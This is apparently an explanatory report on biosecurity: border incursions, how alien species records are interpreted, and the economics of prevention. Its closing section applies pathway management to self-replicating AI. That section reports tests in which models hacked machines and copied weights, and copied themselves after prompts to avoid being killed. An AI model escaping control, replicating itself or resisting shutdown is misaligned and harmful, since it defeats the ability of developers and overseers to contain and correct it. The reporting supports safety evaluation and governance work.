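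*Mycoplasma bovis*, a bacterium that causes disease in cattle, is harder to judge because investigators never proved how it entered the country. A vet's tests confirmed it on a South Island dairy farm in July 2017. The failures after the border are much clearer. According to Rural News, Damien O'Connor, then biosecurity minister, said the outbreak had exposed flaws in the Biosecurity Act and in the national scheme for tracing cattle. If farmers don't record the animals they buy and sell, officials can't find infected herds quickly. In 2018 the government and the cattle industries decided to attempt eradication, at an estimated cost of NZ$886 million over ten years.

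The varroa mite, a parasite of honey bees, looks more like residual risk. Officials found it in June 2022 in surveillance hives at the port of Newcastle, north of Sydney. Australia keeps such hives near ports in case a bee carrying mites arrives by ship. The hives did not detect the mite early enough for eradication to succeed, and in 2023 the government and industry switched to helping beekeepers live with it. Nobody has shown how the mite arrived, so a mistake at the border remains possible.

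In August 2024, officials confirmed tomato brown rugose fruit virus on farms in South Australia. The virus can travel in seed that looks healthy, so visual inspection of the seed would not detect it. In 2025, New Zealand began trying to eradicate the yellow-legged hornet from Auckland. British forecasters had listed this species in 2013 as the Asian hornet. A single mated queen hiding in cargo can found a nest, so even thorough inspection may not keep the species out.

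A pest that gets past the border can cost more if officials fail to eradicate it. In the 2019 review, the Inspector-General counted 20 breaches and incursions of exotic ants in Australia since 2001. Officials had eradicated most of them, but not the red imported fire ants found near Brisbane in 2001. The Inspector-General expected governments to have spent at least A$800 million on ant incursions by 2026.

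### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

New Zealand's government agreed in October 2025 to amend the Biosecurity Act. It argues in the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Regulatory Impact Statement Proposed amendments to the Biosecurity Act 1993* that changes are needed because imports have become more varied and estimated farm losses from pests rose from NZ$1.5 billion in 2009 to NZ$4.3 billion in 2020. The changes include new penalties but leave the agreement with industry largely unchanged, according to KVH, the kiwifruit biosecurity body.

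The most sensitive change concerns compensation for farmers who lose crops or animals in a biosecurity response. Scoop's *$60 Billion Industry Protected With Biosecurity Improvements* reports that regulations or the industry agreement could vary the minimum amounts. Lower payments would save public money, but might also make farmers slower to report sick animals. Most incursions in Australia are found because growers or members of the public report them, so delayed reports could cost more than the lower payments save.

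New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries planned to introduce a bill in 2026 to amend the Biosecurity Act and expected it to become law in late 2027 at the earliest (*Proposed amendments to the Biosecurity Act*, 2024). A separate bill to amend the law on new organisms passed its first reading on 14 May 2026 and went to a select committee (Enviliance, *NZ Government Releases Bill for Major Amendments*, 2026).

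Australia is changing how its governments work together more than it is changing the act. In April 2026, agriculture ministers asked officials for a national reform plan by the end of the year, according to DAFF's *Agriculture ministerial statement on national biosecurity system reform*. DAFF's *Reform of the biosecurity system* (2026) lists work on emergency readiness and on matching funding to risk.

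The National Farmers' Federation supports much of this but wants prevention to become a core priority. It also says governments have not fully implemented many recommendations from earlier reviews. Its strongest criticism is that Australia lacks baseline data on how well the system performs. Without those data, nobody will be able to tell whether the reforms have reduced the number of pests getting in.

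### What other countries can copy

The sea makes New Zealand and Australia easier to protect, because ships and aircraft normally have to arrive at approved ports and airports, where officers can inspect them. Wind still carries in insects, and migratory birds carry in disease. But a country with long land borders also has to deal with road traffic and with species that walk, fly or swim in from a neighbour. Within most of the European Union, a lorry can cross several countries without a routine border check, so a member state can't reach New Zealand's level of protection through border inspection.

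Biosecurity also has political support in both countries because they export a lot of food, and a new pest can quickly close foreign markets. That gives farmers a reason to accept strict rules, report problems and share the cost of a response. A country that imports most of its food, or whose main concern is wildlife, has no equally powerful group with money at stake.

Several parts of the system don't depend on the country being an island. Any country can assess products before it admits them, survey random arrivals and agree in advance who will pay for an emergency. It can also check treatments overseas. Under a scheme that began in July 2024, Australia processed about 62,000 treatment certificates in its first year and rejected about 7,000 of them before the goods arrived.

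A country with land borders lacks the protection of the sea, and the nearest substitute is a neighbour with good biosecurity controls. Australia has no land borders, but since 2024 it has helped Papua New Guinea, its closest neighbour, to train biosecurity staff and reform operations at 22 international ports of entry, because a pest that establishes there is much closer to Australia.

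## Judging whether prevention has slowed the arrival of new species

Researchers have measured the effect of individual controls, but few countries know whether all their controls together have reduced the number of species that establish. The main evidence is the first record, the year in which somebody first reported an alien species as established in a country or region. A species may have arrived decades before anyone noticed it, so the worldwide rise in first records over the past two centuries does not prove that prevention has failed.

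### How a first-record database is built

Seebens and colleagues (2017), in *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide*, collected dated records of alien species from online databases, journals, reports, books and personal collections. They gave each species one standard name and divided the world into 282 regions, mostly countries and islands. They kept only the first record of each species in each region.

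About 87% of the records gave a single year. Where a source gave a short range, such as "1940s", the researchers picked a year at random within it to avoid an artificial peak. They dropped records with ranges longer than 20 years, which left 55,099. After they also removed species that had not become established and records from before 1500, they had 45,813 records of 16,926 species.

A species counts once in every region it reaches, so an insect that people introduce to one European country and then flies to nine others adds ten records. When the researchers counted only the first record on each continent, 56% of the records remained, and the trends were similar but less clear.

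### Two centuries of rising records

The yearly number of first records rose from an average of 7.7 between 1500 and 1800 to a peak of 585 in 1996. More than a third of all the records (37%) date from 1970 to 2014. The trend differs between groups:

| Group | Trend in first records up to 2000 | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, molluscs, crustaceans and algae | Slow rise until about 1950, then a steep one | Accidental arrivals with growing trade |
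| Birds and reptiles | Similar, but less closely linked to trade | Partly the pet trade |
| Plants | Steep rise in the 19th century, high ever since | European settlement, botanic gardens and trade |
| Mammals and fishes | Rise until about 1950, then a fall | Fewer deliberate introductions and stricter rules for animal farms |

New records of fishes did not fall everywhere. In Europe they kept rising, partly because fish still swim in through the Suez Canal. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Biological invasions*, that rates were still rising for every group except mammals.

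Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2018), in *Global rise in emerging alien species*, found that a quarter of first records from 2000 to 2005 were of species that nobody had recorded as alien anywhere before. Screening systems that rely on a species' record in other countries work less well for such species. Rising imports from the traditional source regions could not fully explain the high share. New regions had probably joined the trade network and supplied new species in place of those the old regions had already supplied. The researchers estimate that 1–16% of all species on Earth, depending on the group, could become aliens, so the supply is unlikely to run out soon.

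The best-known global totals come from the IPBES assessment. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 37,000 established alien species, with about 200 new ones a year. Studies have documented harm from more than 3,500 of them. The figure of 200 is far below the 585 records of 1996, probably because it counts each species once rather than once per region.

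The 2025 assessment lists 37,591 species. The newer *A global dataset of native and alien distributions of alien species* (Gómez-Suárez, Laeseke and Seebens, 2025) covers 39,700. The two came out less than four months apart, so most of the difference must come from how the researchers compiled them.

Seebens, Bacher and colleagues, in *Projecting the continental accumulation of alien species through to 2050*, fitted a model to records up to 1950, checked it against the period from 1950 to 2005, and then ran it forward. It projects 36% more established alien species per continent in 2050 than in 2005. Europe gains the most, about 2,500 species. The rate of increase slows only in Australasia. The projection assumes that past trends continue, so it does not estimate what stricter rules would achieve. According to Stellenbosch University, Seebens thinks stricter rules could slow the increase,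 especially in Europe, where he considers the current rules comparatively lax.

### Why records can rise while prevention works

Seebens and colleagues concluded in 2017 that prevention has not been effective enough to keep up with globalisation, but that the numbers would probably have been much worse without it. Many countries also had little policy in place. According to the IPBES summary, 83% of countries have no national law specifically on invasive species, and 45% don't invest in managing them.

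Global trade has grown nearly tenfold in 50 years. If arrivals grew in proportion to trade and new controls stopped 80% of them, about twice as many species would arrive as 50 years ago. Records of new species would therefore rise even though the controls were very effective.

Biologists have also searched harder. In *Invasion trends*, McGeoch, Buba and colleagues simulated a constant flow of introductions and found that changes in search effort alone could produce a steep rise in records. Records can accelerate even when introductions and searching both stay constant, because undiscovered species accumulate and leave more to find each year. *A null model of temporal trends in biological invasion records* (2006) reaches the same conclusion mathematically.

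A species can be present for decades before anyone discovers it. Sediment cores from the northern Adriatic contain shells of an alien bivalve that date from about 25 years before anyone found it alive, according to *Historical ecology of a biological invasion*. MacLachlan, Liebhold and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden patterns of insect establishment risk*, estimated a median delay before discovery of 80 years, with a plausible range of 24 to 98, for plant-feeding Hemiptera in the United States and Canada. This order includes aphids and scale insects. Many of these insects are tiny and do little damage, so few people look for them. Biologists had found 770 established species by 2012, and the researchers' model suggests that another 262 were present but undiscovered.

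An example shows how such delays affect the evidence. Suppose a country opens to trade in 1961, and 100 alien species establish there every year. Each undiscovered species has a 1% chance of being found each year, so half take at least 69 years to find. From 2001, a new law halves the number that establish each year.

| Year | Species establishing | Species discovered | Species discovered if there had been no law |
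|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 100 | 18 | 18 |
| 2000 | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| 2010 | 50 | 35 | 39 |
| 2020 | 50 | 36 | 45 |

Discoveries keep rising for two decades after the law takes effect and never fall, slowly approaching 50 a year as the backlog grows. The law's benefit is the gap between the last two columns, but nobody can observe the last one. This pattern depends on trade having started recently. If 100 species had established every year for centuries, discoveries would have levelled off at 100 a year before the law and fallen after it, but by only 9% in the first 20 years.

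The number of new species recorded can also fall when prevention has not improved. Biologists may take years to identify a newly arrived species and publish the find, and the record may take longer still to reach a database, so counts for the most recent years are always incomplete. In the 2017 data, new records for several groups appear to decline after 2000, and the researchers left those years out of their analysis because of this delay. A government that included them could easily mistake the delay for successful prevention.

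### Comparisons that can isolate the effect of policy

A fairer test divides new establishments by the amount of trade. MacLachlan and colleagues did this for plant-feeding Hemiptera, which often travel on live plants. American plant imports have grown more than 400% since the 1960s, yet the number of new species has stayed fairly steady.

A model estimates how many species established each year from the imports from seven world regions, and how long each species took to find. It accounts for changes in search effort by using the rate at which biologists described North America's native Hemiptera. Between 1962 and 2012, establishments per unit of imports fell by 75% to 99.8%, depending on the source region.

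This is encouraging, but policy can explain only part of the fall. For temperate Asia and for Central and South America, the model suggests that the supply of new species was shrinking. In the model, every region also showed a large decline over time that import volumes did not explain. Better quarantine is a likely cause, but so are changes in shipping and in the plants people buy, and the dates of establishment are too uncertain to test the effect of any particular law. The researchers also measured imports by value, so if Americans switched to more expensive plants, the risk per dollar would fall even if each plant were as likely to carry an insect as before.

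Another approach is to compare regulated species or pathways with unregulated ones. The fall in new mammals fits the idea that governments can control deliberate introductions more easily than accidental ones. Seebens and colleagues (2025) attribute the fall partly to stricter trade regulation, but also to the small number of candidate species, some successful eradications and the fact that mammals are easy to notice. The acclimatisation societies' loss of public support also matters. Plants are a counterexample, because people import most of them deliberately, yet new records stayed high when the researchers had expected them to fall. Some of these records may come from plants already growing in gardens, which can keep escaping long after a ban on new imports.

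In South Africa, introductions of freshwater fish fell significantly after the 1950s, probably because new laws reduced the demand for new species to catch. Introductions of invertebrates generally rose, which makes it less likely that fish introductions only appeared to fall because biologists had stopped looking. However, the people who study fish and invertebrates are usually different, so searches for new fish could have declined separately.

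New Zealand is the usual example of success at the national level. First records of plants dropped there in the 1990s, and the 2017 paper credits the Biosecurity Act of 1993 and the country's use of a permitted list. But the drop may have come too soon for these measures to explain it. Garden plants often take decades to establish in the wild, so many of the plants that would have been recorded for the first time in the 1990s were probably in the country before the act. Less searching or late reporting could also explain the drop.

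Aphids are a better test because nobody imports them on purpose and they can establish soon after they arrive. *New data on the aphid (Hemiptera, Aphididae) fauna of New Caledonia* cites research from 2002 showing that New Zealand's rate of new aphid species had declined dramatically, and gives border controls as the probable reason. However, aphids belong to the same order as the insects with the 80-year delay, so some of the decline may be due to species that had arrived but had not yet been found.

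The same paper shows that a low arrival rate alone is weak evidence that prevention has worked. New Caledonia has gained 0.20 aphid species a year, compared with 0.82 in Hawaii, although the two have similar climates. The main reason is that New Caledonia lay off the major trade routes until recently.

The most convincing design would combine these approaches by following a regulated and an unregulated pathway into the same country, before and after a rule, and adjusting for both traffic and search effort. The Great Lakes evidence comes closest, because the 85% fall in discoveries there matches the timing of a specific rule on ballast tanks. The wood packaging studies avoid the discovery delay by counting live insects at the border, but they can't show how many species later establish.

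### Measuring progress toward the 2030 target

The headline indicator for Target 6 is the number of invasive species "expected to have established" in a country or region per year, according to *Invasive Alien Species*, a guidance page from the Convention on Biological Diversity. The word "expected" allows the estimate to include species nobody has found.

The target's 50% cut also has to be measured from a baseline. According to the Convention's guidance, countries must know their baseline rate, but few have measured one. In the 2050s, biologists will still be discovering species that arrived in the 2010s, so a baseline taken from the 2010s will keep rising.

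Slow reporting makes the comparison worse. Suppose biologists discover 100 species every year, but by 2030 the databases contain 90 for each year of the 2010s and only 60 for each year of the 2020s. The country would report a fall of a third without having prevented any arrivals. Counting only invasive species adds to this error, because researchers need time to document harm, so a recent arrival may not yet count as invasive.

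McGeoch and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate a percentage reduction from raw records alone. One remedy is a model that the statistician Andrew Solow and the economist Christopher Costello published in 2004. It treats the number of species recorded as the product of two unknowns, the number introduced and the chance of noticing them, and assumes that introductions follow a curve:

Introductions in year t = a × e^(βt)

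Introductions are accelerating if β is positive and slowing if it is negative. When McGeoch and colleagues applied the model to invasive plants worldwide, the estimated rate of introduction was below the observed rate in 2000 and probably above it in 1960. Results varied by country, with introductions accelerating in some, stable in others and slowing in the rest.

The model doesn't require data on search effort, which is useful because comparable national data don't exist. But it assumes that search effort changes in only one direction, and its smooth curve can't represent a sudden halving of arrivals after a new law, so it is a poor tool for judging whether such a law worked. McGeoch and colleagues want countries to record how much they search, for example in hectares surveyed or hours spent, and to publish raw and corrected trends side by side until better models are available.

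Governments reviewed progress on all 23 of the framework's targets at a conference in Yerevan in October 2026. The review found the world off track to meet them by 2030, according to CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). In August, the head of the Convention's secretariat had said that fewer than half of the national targets that countries had assessed were on track, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). These findings cover subjects from subsidies to protected areas, and a country can be on track with its plans for invasive species without knowing how many such species are becoming established.

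Governments could use random border surveys to learn sooner whether prevention has slowed arrivals, without waiting for a new species to breed, spread and be discovered. These surveys cover only the pathways that officials choose to sample, and they measure arrivals rather than establishment. But a country that started them now would have several years of comparable figures by 2030.

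## Judging whether prevention costs less than control

Prevention can slow the arrival of harmful species and still cost more than it saves. It is the cheaper choice when its cost, plus the damage and control costs from species that still get through, is less than the damage and control costs would be without it.

That comparison gives the average return on a whole programme, but governments usually have to decide whether to spend a little more or a little less on one they already have. The next dollar may return much less than the average dollar.

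### A worked example

Suppose a beetle has a 5% chance of establishing in a country each year, and an inspection programme cuts this to 1%. After establishing, the beetle does no harm for ten years and then costs $10 million a year in damage and control, indefinitely. Economists discount future costs, because money that isn't needed until later can earn a return in the meantime. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the loss at the moment of establishment is

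L = ($10 million / 0.03) / 1.03^10 ≈ $248 million

The programme lowers the chance of this loss by four percentage points, which seems to make it worth $9.9 million a year. But a beetle kept out this year may still establish next year, so part of what the programme buys is delay. If p is the yearly chance of establishment without the programme, q the chance with it and r the discount rate, the most the programme is worth each year is

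Break-even cost = (p − q) × L × r / (r + p)

Here that is $3.7 million. A programme that costs $2 million a year, and stops if the beetle establishes, would return $1.86 for every dollar. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Break-even cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $3.7 million |
| Discount rate of 1% | $6.0 million |
| Discount rate of 7% | $1.7 million |
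| Damage starts at once | $5.0 million |
| Damage starts after 50 years | $1.1 million |
| Programme cuts the chance only to 3% | $1.9 million |
| Programme cuts the chance only to 4% | $0.9 million |

The $2 million programme would lose money in four of the six variations.

The same example shows why the average return is a poor guide to whether to spend more. Suppose a third million dollars a year would cut the chance of establishment from 1% to 0.75%. The $3 million programme would still return $1.32 for every dollar spent. But its net benefit over time would be only $26 million, compared with $44 million for the $2 million programme, so the agency should stop at $2 million a year.

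### Zebra mussels and a power station

*An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (2002), by Leung, Lodge and colleagues, presents the best-known model of the choice between prevention and control. It covers a single lake with a power station, where invading zebra mussels would clog the pipes. The method works backwards from a final date to find the best combination of prevention and control at each step. The researchers estimated the chance of invasion at 0.7% a month, based on 95 Michigan lakes, of which 56% were still free of mussels after seven years. Each treatment of the pipes costs $1.6 million and kills 95% of the mussels.

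Their rule for prevention follows the same logic as the worked example. Society should pay up to the drop in the chance of invasion multiplied by the difference in value between an uninvaded lake and a newly invaded one. By this rule, cutting that chance by a tenth was worth up to $27,000 a month, or $324,000 a year. A tenth of 0.7% is 0.07 percentage points, so the monthly figure implies that an invasion would cost the power station and its customers about $39 million.

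The $324,000 is the value of protection, not its cost. When the model appeared, nobody had measured the cost or effectiveness of specific ways of keeping mussels out of lakes. Leung and colleagues thought a full-time boat inspection station would cost less than $324,000, but they couldn't show that it would cut the risk by a tenth. They also noted that the US Fish and Wildlife Service had given the states only $825,000 in 2001 to prevent and control all aquatic invaders. That looks low, although most lakes have no power station to protect. However, the model includes only damage to industry and leaves out the native mussels that zebra mussels kill.

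The researchers compared a 25-year plan with a five-year one for a second, hypothetical lake. Prevention was a good investment over 25 years, but over five years the best strategy was to spend nothing on prevention or control. Even the 25-year plan left some risk of invasion, because removing the last of it cost more than it saved.

### Why cautious managers may choose control

Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues (2007), in *Take a risk*, suggest that when managers spend less on prevention than it is worth, the reason is caution. They adapted the zebra mussel model to compare managers who care only about the average outcome with risk-averse managers, who would accept a somewhat worse average in return for more certainty. In the model, the chance of invasion was about 8% a year, and one unit of prevention cut it by 90%.

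More risk-averse managers spent less on prevention and more on control. With a 3% discount rate, the average yearly chance of invasion was 40% higher under a moderately risk-averse manager than under a risk-neutral one, and 115% higher under a highly risk-averse manager. Slight risk aversion made no difference.

Cautious managers may prefer control to prevention, even though cautious people buy insurance. An insurer pays out when the loss happens, but a manager whose prevention fails has to pay for both the prevention and the damage. Money may also be spent keeping out a species that would never have arrived. The benefit of control is more certain because it kills mussels that are already in the pipes.

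Finnoff and colleagues varied their main assumptions from 10% to 350% of the original values, and risk-averse managers still did less prevention on average. They conclude that society does best when managers are willing to take a risk on prevention. That conclusion depends on judging managers by the average result, which is what a risk-neutral manager tries to maximise. Risk aversion as an explanation for underspending is more useful than the ranking of managers, though it comes from a simulation and not from observing real managers.

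The model also identifies conditions in which even a neutral manager should not use prevention:

- Prevention is very expensive or hardly works.
- Control is cheap.
- The invader would do little damage.
- Control works so badly that containing the mussels already present uses up the budget.

### Time lags and spread

Managers also need to know how soon an invader would do harm. *Benefits of invasion prevention* (Epanchin-Niell and Liebhold, 2015) discounts the loss back to the year a species establishes, which is the right starting point for valuing prevention. Other things being equal, prevention is worth more against species that spread early and fast and start doing damage soon after they arrive, and against species whose damage is large and brief rather than small and persistent.

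The researchers applied this to three forest insects in the eastern United States. For each one they counted only its largest type of damage, according to Resources' *Examining the benefits of invasive species prevention*, a summary by Epanchin-Niell:

| Insect | Timing | Damage counted | Total discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald ash borer | Fills its range within about 50 years | Cost to communities of removing ash trees | About $15 billion |
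| Gypsy moth | Begins spreading after 11 years, then takes centuries | Lower house prices | About $250 million |
| Hemlock woolly adelgid | Spreads only after about six decades | Lower house prices | Less than $4 million |

The adelgid, a sap-sucking insect, would have appeared six times as costly, at $21 million, if the researchers had started counting when people first noticed damage. Discounting at 3% over 60 years changes a cost by about the same factor. Estimating the value of prevention from the yearly damage of an already widespread pest can therefore greatly overstate the return.

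On these figures, keeping out the ash borer was worth several thousand times as much as keeping out the adelgid. The estimates are rough, as Epanchin-Niell says, and the adelgid figure would change if it included the loss of hemlock forests as habitat. But an agency has to choose its defences before it knows which kind of insect is coming. Spread rates are fairly predictable for some species, but lags vary a lot and are hard to forecast.

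### What governments have spent

Real spending records might seem a better guide than models. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, added up the costs in InvaCost, the global database used earlier to rank pathways. They kept only costs that somebody had actually incurred and documented reliably between 1960 and 2020, in 2017 US dollars:

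| Type of cost | Total, 1960–2020 |
|---|---|
| Damage | $1,130.6 billion |
| Management after invasion | $72.7 billion |
| Research, education and administration | $15.6 billion |
| Management before invasion | $2.8 billion |
| Mixed management | $4.2 billion |

Spending after invasion was about 26 times spending before it. With less reliable and projected costs included, the ratio was still about 18.

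These ratios show how governments divide their money, but not which use of it achieves more. Governments may spend little on prevention because they neglect it, or because it is cheap and works. Cuthbert and colleagues consider both explanations and favour neglect, because damage has been rising faster than management spending.

The figure for prevention is also certainly too low. Only 24 countries reported any spending specifically on prevention, and the worldwide total for the 2010s averages $162 million a year. Australia's national government probably spends more than that on its border each year, even after adjusting for inflation and the exchange rate. A single report can also distort the totals. Vertebrates seem to receive most of the prevention money that can be assigned to a group of organisms, mainly because of one report on a fish surveillance programme in Mexico.

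The researchers also looked for a direct effect by comparing 102 countries over several decades. Countries that spent more before invasion did not have significantly lower damage. This is weak evidence against prevention, since countries that keep good records of prevention spending probably keep good records of damage too. Still, the largest cost database provides no statistical support for the claim that prevention reduces damage.

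### The cost of waiting

The same study's much-quoted estimate of what delay costs uses a model by Ahmed, Hudgins and colleagues (2021), in *Managing biological invasions*, in which the total damage from a species follows the same S-shape as the invasion curve. By their rule, prevention is worth paying for when it costs less per year than the damage it avoids. But they assume that prevention never fails, and the rule doesn't allow for the chance that the species would not have arrived even without prevention. Most of the model is about how soon people respond after a species has invaded.

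Cuthbert and colleagues fitted this model to the worldwide totals. On average, a country's first recorded management of a species came 10.7 years after the first recorded damage. They estimate that this delay added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions, and that each dollar of management reduced damage by $53.50.

Neither number should be used as the return on prevention, because nearly all the management in the data took place after invasion. The model is therefore evidence for acting early against species that have already arrived. The researchers call it coarse because it pools species and countries with widely varying delays. The $53.50 is also hard to reconcile with the model's totals, which are $4,873 billion of damage without management and $1,291 billion with $158 billion of management, an average saving of about $23 per dollar.

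### What Australia's system is worth

The most ambitious valuation of prevention covers Australia's entire biosecurity system. According to Dodd (2020), in *An ounce of biosecurity prevention is worth two pounds of cure*, keeping the system running will avoid A$314 billion in damage, at an average return of 30 to one. Aaron Dodd, who led the work at CEBRA, a biosecurity research centre at the University of Melbourne, describes it in the university's *Dollar value put on Australia's biosecurity system* as the first successful valuation of a biosecurity system anywhere.

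The estimate of A$314 billion in avoided damage covers 50 years and assets worth more than A$5.7 trillion, according to Vinehealth Australia's *Biosecurity worth 314 billion* (2021). The avoided damage is therefore about 5.5% of the value of those assets, which is plausible. Dividing A$314 billion by 30 gives a cost of about A$10.5 billion.

The ratio measures the return on each dollar that the Australian Government invests, but state governments, importers and consumers also bear costs. The system also includes quick eradication of pests that get past the border, so the return doesn't come from prevention alone. And because the estimate compares the present system with having none, it is little help in deciding whether Australia should spend more. Dodd evidently saw this gap and began a further project on the marginal return, which he describes in *CEBRA Research Webinar #3*.

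CEBRA describes a 2021 estimate of nearly A$250 billion over 30 years as outdated and is working on a replacement. The 2021 figure lacked current estimates of pest damage, a value for marine biosecurity and a full set of measures before and after the border. CEBRA expects including these to raise the total, but the extra measures would also add costs, so the ratio of benefits to costs could rise or fall.

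### The 100-to-1 ratio

Campaigners and agencies often say that a dollar spent on prevention saves $100. The number comes from a version of the invasion curve with a return written under each stage. One example is in Edendale's *Eastern region pest animal strategy 2020-2030*, a regional plan from the Australian state of Victoria:

| Response | Return on each dollar |
|---|---|
| Prevention | $100 |
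| Eradication | $25 |
| Containment | $5–10 |
| Protecting valuable sites | $1–5 |

The figure labels these returns "indicative only" and gives no species, time span or discount rate, so they can't be checked. A book from CSIRO Publishing includes a curve with returns on investment and credits it to Victoria's environment department. The returns therefore appear to come from the Victorian Government, whose 2010 framework is usually cited as the curve's source. That framework rates early eradication as almost as cost-effective as prevention, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold difference in their returns.

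The ratio is best treated as a government's rough illustration. In the worked example, the return would be 100 to one only if the inspection programme cost about $37,000 a year.

Ratios that large occur in single cases. Cuthbert and colleagues describe a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport that New Zealand removed for about NZ$1.4 million. If the ants had established, they would have done at least NZ$318 million of damage a year, more than 200 times the cost of removing them. But this was an eradication, and the calculation assumes that the colony would have spread. It also leaves out what New Zealand spent searching for ants in years when it found none.

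### What the comparisons leave out

Cost databases mostly cover species that have done enough damage for somebody to measure. Fewer than 1% of the alien species in the European Union have documented costs, according to *Unveiling the hidden economic toll of biological invasions in the European Union*. Multiplying the average recorded cost by the number of species arriving will therefore exaggerate the benefit of prevention. However, the recorded total is probably lower than the true damage, because the costs of many harmful species have never been estimated and harm to wildlife is rarely given a monetary value.

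The benefits of prevention are also hard to measure because an invasion that never happens causes no damage to count. New Zealand has one of the strongest prevention systems in the world, yet *Building a synthesis of economic costs of biological invasions in New Zealand* finds that damage there is growing and far exceeds spending on management. This doesn't show that the system has failed, because a species that arrived a century ago can still be spreading. A fair test would compare actual damage with the damage New Zealand would have suffered with weaker borders, which can only be modelled. Every estimate of a national return rests on a similar assumption, so it helps to check that assumption before considering the ratio of benefits to costs.

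Most of the totals above also leave out costs to trade, such as delays, treatments and products that never reach the market. These costs can be larger than an agency's own budget, so counting only government spending makes prevention look cheaper than it is. Including them doesn't necessarily reverse the result. The models described earlier for plant screening and wood packaging both included some costs to trade and still showed a net benefit on average.

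*Slowing the insect invasion* (Ecological Society of America, 2014) argues that delaying an invasion has economic value even if the species eventually arrives. It reports the objection that prevention only delays invasions, and that many of the species it stops would have done little harm. Postponing the $248 million loss in the worked example by one year saves $7.2 million at a 3% discount rate. At 1%, the same delay saves less, so people who give great weight to the future should care more about keeping a species out for good.

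The point about harmless species is harder to answer. Choices (2006), an economics magazine, notes that prevention measures can't always separate harmful arrivals from harmless ones, so an agency has to pay to stop both. Suppose a pathway carries 1,000 species, each with a 0.1% chance of establishing in any year, and a treatment prevents 80% of establishments. If 100 of those species would each do as much damage as the beetle and the rest are harmless, stopping one harmful species is worth only about $190,000 a year. That wouldn't pay for much of a programme, even if officials knew which species to target.

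A single treatment that works on every species in the pathway is worth about $19 million a year, because it acts on all 100 harmful species at once. This is the economic case for measures such as heating pallets and treating ballast water. The treatment's value depends heavily on the share of species that are harmful. If only 10 of the 1,000 species were harmful, it would be worth about $1.9 million a year, and a government that paid $5 million for it would have done better to wait and control the few harmful species that arrived.

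## Applying pathway management to releases of self-replicating AI

Training an AI model adjusts its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An AI system replicates autonomously when it copies itself to new computers and obtains the resources to keep running without human help. If this happened outside a laboratory, the copies, like invasive species, would become harder to remove as they spread.

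Several writers have compared AI with invasive species. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports on a study of future AI systems that could reproduce and evolve. According to the study, imperfect attempts to control their reproduction would favour the systems best at escaping. *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026), a personal blog post, compares AI models with few safeguards to cane toads, because both face few natural checks. But those models spread mainly because people choose to download them, so garden plants would be a closer match. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

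Nobody designed the pathway categories for AI, but each route by which a model could get loose has a rough equivalent:

| Route | Closest category | Who could block it | Existing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes the weights | Release | The developer | Safety tests and reports before publication |
| Somebody sets an AI agent loose on purpose | Release | Companies that host models or rent out computers | Monitoring of accounts for misuse |
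| A model gets out during training or testing | Escape | The developer and its testing contractors | Isolation from the internet, monitoring and emergency shutdown |
| A thief takes the weights | Escape | The developer's security staff | Access controls |
| Other software carries the model | Contaminant | Software repositories | Scanning for malicious packages and removing them |
| A running copy spreads to more machines | Unaided | Device makers and owners | Passwords and security updates |

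Here, an agent is a model with tools that let it act on a computer. Theft of a model counts as an escape because the owner meant to keep it confined, as with farmed mink that activists set free.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a similar approach to responsibility. It recommends that governments require developers, hosting services, companies that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. As with species, responsibility is clearest at the top of the table, because only a few companies train the largest models, while millions of people own the machines to which a copy might spread.

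### What models have done in tests

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a threat model of "rogue replication". METR considered whether copies of an AI model could earn money, obtain processors and stay hidden, and found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. The argument concerned more capable future systems, so it needed testing.

The UK AI Security Institute followed in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can obtain resources, get model weights out of the system holding them, run them on new computers and keep them running. None of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. They could do many of the separate tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long.

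Later models can do much more. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, measured how often models could break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy there:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, earlier generation) | 0% |
| Opus 4 (Anthropic, earlier generation) | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (published weights) | 6–19% |
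| Qwen3.6-27B (published weights) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | 81% |

A successful copy could repeat the process on another machine. However, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, so their results do not show that they could get their own weights out of their developers' data centres.

Models sometimes replicate without a direct order. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Such prompts still give a model a strong reason to replicate, so the result doesn't show how often models would replicate in ordinary use.

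Small models matter because they don't need a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with models that could run on cheap household devices. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters, though slowly, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each.

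In a separate test, the researchers put a self-copying program on one machine in a simulated network of eight. GLM-5.2, a larger model whose weights a Chinese company has published, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

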